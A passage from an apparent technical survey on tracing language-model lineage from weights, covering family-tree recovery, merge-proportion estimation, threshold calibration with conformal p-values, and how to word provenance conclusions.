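Developers usually add image or sound input to an existing language model by connecting a separate encoder and training the combination. The examiner can set the encoder aside and compare the language layers as with any fine-tuned model. AWM scores range from 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 99.9% for LLaVA models built on Llama.

REEF does little better than chance on the same models. LLaVA 1.5 7B has almost the same Q and K matrices as Llama 2 7B, yet its REEF score is only 0.40 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs. Such similar weights should produce similar activations on the same text, so the low score may come from how the test fed in text or read out the activations. If so, REEF works better on these models than the test suggests.

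### A procedure for models of different depth or width

1. Read both models' shapes, and note any differences in the number of blocks, residual coordinates, hidden units and attention heads.
2. To compare weights, use the embeddings of shared tokens to pair each residual coordinate of the narrower model with a different coordinate of the wider one. Leave out the coordinates that remain. If the widths are equal, try the original order first.
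3. Score every block of one model against every block of the other. AWM's comparison of Q and K needs the pairing from step 2, but the robust test does not.
4. Look at the whole grid before pairing any blocks. Inherited blocks usually form a rising line of clear matches. If the developer repeated a block to make the model deeper, two blocks will match the same original.
5. Pair the blocks to get an overall score. AWM allows any order, while GhostSpec keeps the blocks in order and charges a penalty for skipped ones.
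6. Within each pair of blocks, match the hidden units to see which ones the smaller model kept.
7. Repeat every step with unrelated models of the same two shapes. Searching for the best match raises scores by chance, and these controls show by how much.

Models made deeper by repeating layers show why more than one score is useful. SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B both extend Mistral 7B in the same general way. Liu and colleagues report a CKA of 0.99 between Mistral 7B and Mistral-11B but 0.32 between Mistral 7B and SOLAR, while FNF gives the two pairs nearly the same score.

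### Where tests are missing

No published test appears to include a descendant whose further training used as many tokens as its base model's original training. Weight decay could remove most of the inherited values in such a model, and nobody has shown whether the order of its hidden units would survive. Researchers could study this cheaply by retraining a small open model on as many tokens as it was first trained on and comparing it with the original at regular intervals.

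Evidence on large mixture-of-experts models is also limited. AWM's upcycling test used dense base models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some recent large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, store keys and values in a compressed form and have no ordinary K matrix, so AWM would have to be changed to compare them with a conventional base model. Applying Zhu and colleagues' localized test to individual experts would avoid that problem, but they tested only dense models.

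## Reconstructing family trees and merges from weights

The methods described so far compare two models at a time. With a large collection of related models, an examiner may also want to know which model each one came from directly. Most similarity scores are symmetric, so they can't show which of two models is the parent. Merges are even harder to trace because a merged model has several parents.

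### From distances to a tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduced MoTHer, a method that builds family trees from weights. It first groups models by weight distance, which separates the descendants of different base models. Within each group, it then uses weight distance to find likely parent-child pairs and kurtosis to decide which model in each pair is the parent.

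The weight distance is the Euclidean distance between matching layers, averaged over all layers. Kurtosis measures how many weights lie far from the average:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

where w is a weight and μ is the layer's mean. The values −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, six zeros and 2 have a kurtosis of 4. MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of the layers. In experiments on vision models, this sum rose during general pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have a lower value than its parent.

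For example, suppose B and C are fine-tunes of A, and D is a fine-tune of B. The distances and kurtosis values below are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3.9 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 7.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| C | 6 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.4 |

The distances assume that each fine-tuning run changes the weights at right angles to the others. D is therefore √(4² + 3²) = 5 from A. MoTHer builds the tree in three steps:

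1. Give every possible parent-child link a cost equal to the distance between the two models.
2. Add a penalty if the supposed parent has the lower kurtosis. The penalty is 0.3 times the average entry in the distance table, or 1.2 here.
3. Find the tree with the lowest total cost in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. The Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm does this efficiently.

The tree with the lowest total has the links A→B, A→C and B→D, which add up to 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. Starting the same tree at B would raise the total to 14.2, because B has a lower kurtosis than A. A fixed distance cut-off would do worse than this procedure, since A is closer to its grandchild D than to its child C.

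The result depends heavily on the kurtosis values. If B's kurtosis were 4.0 instead of 3.6, the tree rooted at B would total 13 and the correct tree 14.2. MoTHer would then make B the ancestor of the whole family.

### Accuracy on vision models

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on vision transformers that they had fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if it connected the right two models in the right direction.

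| Collection | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters of different ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA adapters of one rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning mixed | 105 | 83% or 90% |
| One tree with five levels | 121 | 79% |

Each collection of 105 models contains five trees with unrelated roots, and MoTHer separated these trees perfectly when given the number of trees.

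For collections of only LoRA adapters, MoTHer measures the distance between two models by the rank of their difference instead of Euclidean distance. An adapter of rank r changes each matrix along at most r independent directions, while two siblings can differ along as many directions as their ranks combined. On adapters of different ranks, accuracy was 100% with this measure and 78% with Euclidean distance.

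The method still works after heavy pruning. On a separate set of fully fine-tuned models, setting 90% of the weights to zero lowered accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, MoTHer got three of the four links right. Its one error was to place version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. The test also relied on a human judgement that the later versions came from further general training rather than fine-tuning, a choice that reverses the kurtosis rule.

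### When the direction cue fails

MoTHer needs to know whether a model's last stage of training made it more general or more specialized. This can be unclear, which is a serious weakness in a dispute. Code Llama, for example, specializes in code but had very long further training. Kurtosis also stopped falling steadily when training failed to converge, and it became noisy once the validation loss levelled off. Even under controlled conditions, the errors in two of the five trees of fully fine-tuned models came from wrong parent-child directions.

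In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested kurtosis on 176 language models from 16 families. They compared it with a rule that picks the model with the smaller weights as the parent, and with two versions of their own method.

| Method | Correct parent, all pairs | Correct parent, preference-trained models | Correct root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis (MoTHer) | 74.4% | 53.3% | 3 of 16 |
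| Smaller weights | 76.9% | 66.7% | 3 of 16 |
| Witness Overlap, cosine | 95.3% | 91.4% | 15 of 16 |
| Witness Overlap, singular directions | 93.5% | 86.4% | 16 of 16 |

For models trained on preferences or with reinforcement learning, kurtosis is barely better than a coin toss.

Witness Overlap uses a third model from the same family, the witness, to decide which of two models is the parent. Suppose a parent has two children, and u and v are the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights. Seen from the parent, the children lie in the directions u and v, which are usually almost at right angles. Seen from the first child, the parent lies in the direction −u and the sibling in the direction v − u. Both directions contain −u, so they point partly the same way. If ρ is the cosine between u and v, and λ is the length of u divided by the length of v, the cosine seen from the child is

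(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

This cosine is 0.71 when the two changes are equal in length and at right angles. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the likely parent. In the four-model example, with C as the witness, the cosine is 0 at A and 4/7.2 = 0.55 at B, so the test correctly identifies A as B's parent. In the real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the child.

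The rule fails when ρ is greater than λ/2, meaning that the child changed far less than the witness or that both changed in much the same direction. For instance, three preference-trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed in almost identical ways. The cosine version of the rule failed in 73 of 1,542 combinations of parent, child and witness. Averaging over all available witnesses raised its accuracy to 99.4%.

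These results may not generalize to deeper trees, because the test identifies the model from which others branch. In the main experiment, that model is always the root, since each family consists of a base model and descendants that their model cards list as direct. In a deeper tree, the test can give the wrong answer. For example, if D is the witness for A and B, the cosine is 0.8 at A and 0 at B, which makes B look like A's parent. Li and colleagues say that their validation does not cover complex family trees.

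No method that uses only distances can solve this problem. If the true history were D→B→A→C, with changes of the same sizes, every distance in the table would be unchanged.

Links between models are much easier to find than their directions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) used distances between weights to recover every link, ignoring direction, in 25 small trees of language models. Once the root of a tree is known, the directions follow, because every link points away from the root. An examiner should therefore focus on finding out which model came first, and release dates may be better evidence of this than the weights.

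Ogawa and colleagues also tried to recover the trees without access to weights, using the probabilities each model assigns to text. Even with the root given, their method found the correct parent for only 74% of models using the original fine-tuning examples, and for 56% using new examples of the same kind. Trees built from models' behaviour, such as the one in *LLM DNA* (2025), show functional similarity rather than inheritance.

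### How many models document their parents

The usual estimate that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lack parentage information comes from two counts by overlapping teams. Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 models for the MoTHer paper. About 36% had no model card, the page where a publisher describes a model. Many others had cards with nothing useful about the model's origin, which brought the total to about 60%. The remaining cards often named only the original base model. From a manual check of 500 cards, the team estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the immediate parent, so at most about one model in five has a documented parent.

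*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 60% both as models without any documentation and as missing links, but also reports that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent. Some models have no parent to list because their developers trained them from scratch, but these are probably a small minority.

Documentation can fill some of the gaps for well-known models. *Model Maps* (2026) traces the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from public technical reports. Tracing ancestry by hand is too slow for a repository that held nearly three million models by July 2026.

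### The Model Atlas

The Model Atlas is a proposed map of all public models, with arrows from each model to those made from it. Horwitz and colleagues started with 1.3 million models on Hugging Face and filled in missing links by hand in the 800 largest groups. About 400,000 of the models then had at least one known parent or child. The published map shows about 63,000 models.

The documented links revealed regular patterns, which the team turned into rules for finding missing links:

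- **Copies have no children.** An exact or quantized copy is about as far from every other model as the original is, so distance can't show which of them is the parent. Of the quantized models with documented links, 99.41% have no children, so the method never treats a copy as a parent.
- **Parents appear first.** In 99.73% of documented pairs, the parent has the earlier upload date.
- **Checkpoints form chains and experiments form fans.** Developers sometimes publish successive snapshots of one training run, and sometimes several separate fine-tunes of one model. If a model's nearest relatives in weight are also nearest in time, the method treats them as a chain and picks the closest earlier model. Otherwise it picks the oldest of the nearest relatives.
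- **A model can have several parents.** The method takes the parents of merged models from their model cards if the cards list them.

The team tested these rules on three groups of real models. A simple baseline attaches every model to the parent with the most known children.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B group | Llama 3.2 1B group | Stable Diffusion 2 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atlas rules | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |
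| Atlas without the quantization rule | 70.6% | 36.6% | 84.9% |
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Most common parent | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |

MoTHer does far worse here than on its own benchmark, and on the Llama group it does worse than the simple baseline. Much of the difficulty comes from quantized copies. Without its rule for handling them, even the Atlas method loses more than half its accuracy on the Llama group. The comparison also favours the Atlas method because MoTHer uses neither upload dates nor model cards.

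The Atlas rules are better suited to organizing a repository than to settling a dispute. The percentages behind them come from models whose publishers documented the parents, and publishers who hide a model's origin may behave differently. Upload dates can also give the wrong order of descent, because a developer could copy a leaked model and publish the result before the original came out.

### Why merges break a tree

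A tree gives each model one parent, so it can't represent a merge of several models. If someone averages B and C from the earlier example, the new model is at a distance of 3.6 from B, C and their shared parent A, so choosing its parent by distance would be arbitrary. Merges are common among language models, about 35 times as frequent as among vision models, according to Horwitz and colleagues.

Pairwise scores can identify the parents of a merge if those parents are unrelated. In a small experiment for the MoTHer paper, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of unrelated vision transformers, fine-tuned the results and identified both parents every time. But the scores didn't show how much each parent had contributed. When a model trained on ImageNet was merged equally with one trained using a method called DINO, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the ImageNet model and 0.192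 with the DINO model. The ImageNet model probably dominated the average because its weights were about five times as large.

Parents that share a base, as most do in language-model merges, are much harder to tell apart. *AttnDiff* reports raw cosines of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 between a merged model and its three parents. Such scores show that the models are related but give almost no information about how much each parent contributed.

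### Recovering the proportions of a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates the proportions from a small sample of the weights. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 entries from each matrix. The matrix's type, layer and size, along with a fixed seed, determine where the blocks are, so the tool reads the same positions in every model with the same layout. For a 7B model, it downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.

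Sampling the same positions matters because most merging methods calculate each entry separately, as a weighted sum of the parents' matching entries. The sampled entries y of the merged model are then the same weighted sum of the parents' sampled entries x₁, x₂ and so on:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Least squares can estimate the weights α, but the parents' columns of numbers are nearly identical because they share a base. Bin Adil and Aamir found that an ordinary fit to such columns gives unreliable results. They solve this by requiring the weights to add up to 1. With x₀ as the base model's entries, the equation becomes

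y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The fit now compares only what fine-tuning changed, and separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in very different directions.

The merge of B and C shows the difference. Suppose three sampled entries are (100, 100, 100) in A, (104, 100, 100) in B, (100, 106, 100) in C and (102, 103, 100) in the merged model. B and C have a cosine similarity of 0.999, and the merged model has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with each of them. Subtracting A leaves changes of (4, 0, 0) for B, (0, 6, 0) for C and (2, 3, 0) for the merged model, which is half of B's change plus half of C's.

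The constraint also covers merges that add several fine-tuning changes to a base. If the changes have weights λ₁ and λ₂, the result is a weighted sum in which the base has weight 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. Slerp, another common method, interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, but the results are almost the same when the parents are this similar.

### Tests against published recipes

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B in proportions that vary from layer to layer. In the attention matrices, one parent's share goes from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, with rises and falls in between. The MLPs follow the opposite pattern. modelDNA recovered both patterns by fitting each layer separately. Its estimates correlate with the published recipe at 0.999 for attention, where the largest error is 0.048, and at 0.970 for the MLPs. The main MLP error is in the first layer, where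 the two parents are almost identical, so no method could separate their shares.

A single fit to the whole model gives weights of 0.644 and 0.356, although each parent's share averages 0.5 across the layers in the published recipe. This fit gives more influence to the matrices where the parents differ most. An examiner should therefore rely on the layer-by-layer results when the proportions vary between layers.

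Monarch-7B combines three related models, using a method that randomly drops some of the fine-tuning changes:

| Parent | Published weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

The largest error is 0.011, yet the tool labels the result ambiguous instead of declaring a merge. It decides by measuring the share of the best single parent's error that disappears when it fits several parents together. This share is close to 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge with later fine-tuning. But it can reach about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit slightly. The tool therefore requires a share of at least 0.30 to declare a merge. NeuralPipe is above this threshold at 0.78, and Monarch is below it at 0.219.

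Monarch's score is low partly because the merge dropped changes at random, keeping each with probability 0.6. If it scaled up the surviving changes to preserve the average, as such methods normally do, the random error would be about 0.8 times the size of the changes. Two of the parents are also very similar, with a correlation of 0.987 between their changes. The sample was apparently large enough to average out most of the random error in the weights, but a weighted sum still can't closely reproduce the individual entries.

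The evidence that the method works is good but limited to these two recipes. The method also rejects merges that change the number of layers.

### When a parent is missing

The fit can only divide a model among the candidates the examiner supplies. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone. When Bin Adil and Aamir included Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a weight of 1.000 and the decoys almost nothing. When they left Monarch out and supplied more distant ancestors, one grandparent received a weight of 0.44. The tool correctly did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but anyone who read only the fitted weights could have mistaken them for the proportions of a merge.

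Tree recovery has the same problem. If B were missing from the four-model example, D would attach to A, which is its ancestor but not its parent. Missing models are common. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models listed as the source of another model were no longer on Hugging Face. Deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone broke 3,038 references. Private models never appear there. An inferred parent is therefore only the closest match among the models the examiner has.

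## Setting thresholds and stating a verdict

Code Llama's centered residual score against Llama 2 is 0.336, on a scale where an exact copy scores 1. Whether this indicates descent depends on how high independent models score and how likely descent was before the test.

### Calibrating against independent models

The simplest calibration compares the base model with n models known to be independent of it, then counts how many score at least as high as the suspect. Thakur and Khoury turn this count into a conformal p-value:

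p = (1 + number of independent models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1)

The permutation test uses the same formula, with reordered copies in place of other models. The conformal version is valid if an independent suspect's score is equally likely to take any rank among the controls' scores. The controls' scores don't need to follow any particular distribution.

Thakur and Khoury's controls for Llama 2 were seven independent models with the same layout. All three descendants score higher than all seven controls, so each gets a p-value of 1/8, the lowest possible with seven controls. Vicuna, despite its score of 0.996, gets the same p-value as Code Llama. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes this inability to support very confident statements as a limitation, or perhaps a strength. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, and reaching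 0.01 requires at least 99, which is probably more independent models than exist for most layouts.

Thakur and Khoury call a suspect related if it outscores every control. With seven controls, an independent suspect has a 1 in 8 chance of doing so. The seven include two versions of OpenLLaMA and two of Baichuan, so they come from five developers. If one developer's models tend to score alike, the seven controls provide evidence closer to that of five, and five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6.

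This rule also makes the threshold depend on a single model. The paper's table gives OpenLLaMA a score of 0.0004, while its text puts all seven controls below 0.00005. The discrepancy doesn't change the verdict on Code Llama, but the verdict on a suspect scoring 0.0002 would depend on which figure is right.

A conformal p-value does not reflect how far the suspect's score is from the controls' scores. Code Llama's score is far above every control's, which is strong evidence. Using that gap to calculate a smaller p-value would require an assumption about how often independent models score far above the rest. An examiner can avoid this assumption by reporting the rank and the gap separately.

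The same formula is also useful for the Pangu dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued for days about the correlation of 0.927 before anyone compared it with scores for unrelated pairs. Chen and colleagues later measured 27 unrelated pairs, and five scored higher than 0.927, which gives a conformal p-value of 6/28, or 0.21. This is only approximate, because the pairs share models and the two papers' calculations may differ.

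The p-value will be too small if the controls resemble the base model less than an independent suspect would. A control that secretly descends from the base model makes the p-value too large. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this second effect in general terms. If one of the seven Llama 2 controls were a disguised fine-tune scoring 0.99, Code Llama's p-value would rise from 1/8 to 2/8. Such a control could hide a descendant, but wouldn't lead to a false accusation.

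### What zero errors show

If a method's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent pairs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit on f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zeng and colleagues found no false positives in 90 unrelated pairs, which gives an upper limit of about 3.3% on the false-positive rate. Bin Adil and Aamir found none in 107, for a limit of 2.8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unrelated pairs with no false positives, and below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

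These limits are too low when pairs share models. The 90 pairs come from 20 models, each of which appears in nine pairs. If each model is used only once, they form ten pairs, and ten error-free comparisons give a limit of 26%. The appropriate limit is between 3% and 26%, because pairs that share a model still provide some separate information.

Thakur and Khoury use similar reasoning to put the effective sample size of their own tests on small residual MLPs at three, because the 84 unrelated pairs involve only three independently trained reference models. Even if three comparisons produced no errors, the false positive rate could still be as high as 63%.

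### Screening and prior odds

Suppose an examiner compares a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated candidates, using a test with a 1% false positive rate. On average, the test will produce ten false matches. If the true ancestor is also on the list and the test finds it, there will be about 11 matches, each with only about a 9% chance of being correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds of descent after a match = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

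The table shows the probability of descent after a match, for a test that finds every descendant.

| Probability of descent before the test | 3% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 9% | 91% |

The starting probability of descent depends on why the examiner is looking at this pair. In the Llama3-V case, the copied special symbols made descent plausible before anyone compared weights. Shao and colleagues don't include choosing suspects in their definition of auditing, but note that an examiner may choose them for similar performance, functionality or parameter counts. Independent models built with similar recipes often share these features too, so such similarities raise the odds of descent only modestly.

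Comparing one suspect with many possible bases has the same effect. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, has a reference database of 37 base models. If each comparison had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, an unrelated suspect would have a 31% chance of matching at least one base. To keep the overall risk at 1%, each comparison would need a cut-off of about 0.00027, and a conformal p-value that small takes about 3,700 controls.

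A practical solution is to use similarity scores to draw up a shortlist, then apply an exact test of independent training to each model on it. The second test should rely on a different kind of evidence. Two scores based on layer curves, for example, could both wrongly indicate descent when the models only share a training recipe.

### Thresholds in published evaluations

Shao and colleagues warn that the usual emphasis on AUROC and accuracy can make methods look more useful than they are. In their own results, a simple baseline that compares the average embeddings of models' answers has an accuracy of 87.9%, even though its AUROC is 0.581, only slightly better than guessing. Only about one in seven of the benchmark's 1,937 comparisons involves two models from the same lineage, so calling every pair unrelated would be right about 86% of the time.

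Methods with similar AUROCs can also perform differently at a low false positive rate. Zhang and Zheng tested HuRef and SELF on 65 models from the same benchmark. HuRef's AUROC was 0.987 and SELF's was 0.986, but at a 1% false positive rate, HuRef detected 88.8% of descendants and SELF detected 97.9%.

The true positive rate at 1% false positives also has a weakness, because researchers usually set the threshold after seeing all the scores. Zeng and colleagues tested only 90 unrelated pairs, so a single false positive would be a rate of 1.1%. Their "1% false positives" therefore means no false positives, with the threshold just above the highest score for an unrelated pair.

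*SetPrint* (2026), which compares how models' answers change when a prompt changes slightly, acknowledges that none of its three measures depends on a particular threshold. Such measures are useful for comparing methods, but they don't test the threshold an examiner would apply to a new suspect model. A fair test would set the threshold on one group of models and count the errors on another group with different base models. Zhang and Zheng report an accuracy of 99.6% for SELF at a single threshold, but this is a fair test only if they chose the threshold before seeing those scores.

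Methods that answer only yes or no are harder to use cautiously, because the examiner has no threshold to raise. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares its own continuous score with two such methods and reports that these methods have a strong tendency to call unrelated models related.

### The modelDNA verdict engine

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation a worse failure than a missed descendant, and designed modelDNA to withhold a verdict when the evidence is unclear. It compares a suspect with each base in its database as follows:

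1. Check the layouts. If the numbers of layers differ, skip the layer-by-layer comparisons and report the mismatch.
2. Calculate four signals: the correlation of standard-deviation curves, the similarity of gains and biases, the cosine of sampled weights, and the correlation of leading singular values.
3. Replace any missing signal with its average for unrelated pairs.
4. Combine the signals into a probability using logistic regression. The coefficients can't be negative, so a higher similarity never lowers the probability.
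5. Report a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, report "same family, unresolved".
6. If the suspect matches bases from two families, report a likely merge. If it matches two bases from one family with probabilities within 0.03 of each other, report a tie.

The tool then uses the weight cosine, along with hashes of the tensor list and the tokenizer, to classify a match as an exact copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune or a more heavily trained descendant. It can also report insufficient evidence. It flags a publisher's account as inconsistent only if the publisher names a parent and the weights contradict that claim, so it doesn't flag a blank parent field.

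The third step treats a missing signal as evidence against a match, although Bin Adil and Aamir say it keeps the signal from counting either way. Suppose the weight cosine is usually about 0.99 for related pairs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the cosine can't be calculated because the matrices have different shapes, the tool fills in a value close to 0, as if it had compared the weights and found no similarity. This protects independent models from false accusations, but it makes "no match" weak evidence when signals are missing.

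They tested the tool on LineageBench, a set of 15 models whose parents the publishers document. The main results cover 13 of these and eight candidate bases:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct parent ranked first | 13 of 13 |
| Lowest probability for a related pair | 0.943 |
| Highest probability for an unrelated pair | 0.660 |
| Unrelated pairs at or above 0.90 | 0 of 107 |

The paper states that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but the unrelated pair scored 0.660. Under its rules, the tool would label those two models as possibly belonging to the same family. A reader could easily mistake that for a formal accusation.

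The 107 unrelated pairs also involve at most 21 models, because each pair consists of either one of the 13 suspects and a base from another family, or two of the eight bases. A light fine-tune of Mistral 7B stays so close to its base that comparing it with Llama 2 mostly repeats the comparison of Mistral with Llama 2. The eight bases form at most 28 pairs, and 28 error-free comparisons would give an upper limit on the false-positive rate of about 10% instead of 2.8%.

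LineageBench excludes incorrect candidate parents from the suspect's own family because some of them share its ancestry. This is reasonable for two versions of Mistral 7B, but it may also exclude models from the same series that share a training recipe but not weights, which would be a harder test.

The probabilities are uncertain. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the regression to small synthetic models, and acknowledge that 13 related pairs are too few to check whether a probability of 0.94 is accurate. They advise relying on the rankings and verdicts instead. A fitted probability also depends on the share of related pairs in the data used to fit it, so it would be too high in a search where nearly every candidate is unrelated.

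### When methods disagree

Different methods measure different things, so a conflict between them can be informative.

| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High activation similarity, no match between aligned weights | Similar training data, without shared weights | Activation scores for other independent models |
| Similar answers, no weight match | Distillation or similar training data | Training records |
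| Similar layer curves, no match between aligned weights | A similar training recipe | Same-series controls |
| Matching tokenizer or embeddings only | Reuse of those parts | Attention and MLP weights |
| Low raw cosine, high score on an invariant that keeps directions | Shared weights in a different arrangement | File conversion, then an alignment of the units |
| Clear match in some blocks only | Partial inheritance | Each matrix in the matching blocks |
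| Raw cosine near 1 across the large matrices | Shared weights | Dates and possible common ancestors |
| No match on any weight comparison | No evidence of descent | Whether heavy retraining or a small merge share is plausible |

OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 fit the first pattern, with a high REEF score and an AWM score near zero. Bin Adil and Aamir treat low direct similarity combined with high invariant similarity as a warning sign by itself. However, their invariant signal uses only singular values, so the same pattern with HuRef's invariants would be stronger evidence.

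Descent can also leave too little trace to detect. Zhang and Zheng report that every method they tested missed dot-v2.7, a merged model containing a very small share of TinyLlama. Deliberate evasion has defeated some fingerprints too, so a low score is weaker evidence against descent than a high score is for it.

### Wording the conclusion

Thakur and Khoury stress that their score is not a legal determination, and recommend combining it with release records and human review. For every positive finding, Bin Adil and Aamir say only that the weights are statistically consistent with derivation. This wording is cautious but not very informative, because the same result may be equally consistent with independent training. A useful statement also includes how often independently trained models produce a similar result.

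The examiner should identify the exact files by their hashes, list every base model tested, and record whether the threshold was fixed beforehand. Published results for Code Llama would support a statement like this:

Code Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same layout and a centered residual score of 0.336. Seven independently trained models with that layout score no higher than 0.0004 against Llama 2 7B. With only seven controls, ranking the scores cannot give a p-value below 1/8. A separate test of the order of the hidden units gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, assuming that the training of Llama 2 7B treated all hidden units alike. Together, these results are very strong evidence that the two models' weights share an origin. The weights do not show which model came first or whether both descend from a third, but the developer's documentation names Llama 2 as the parent. These results do not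 address whether the developer had permission to use it.
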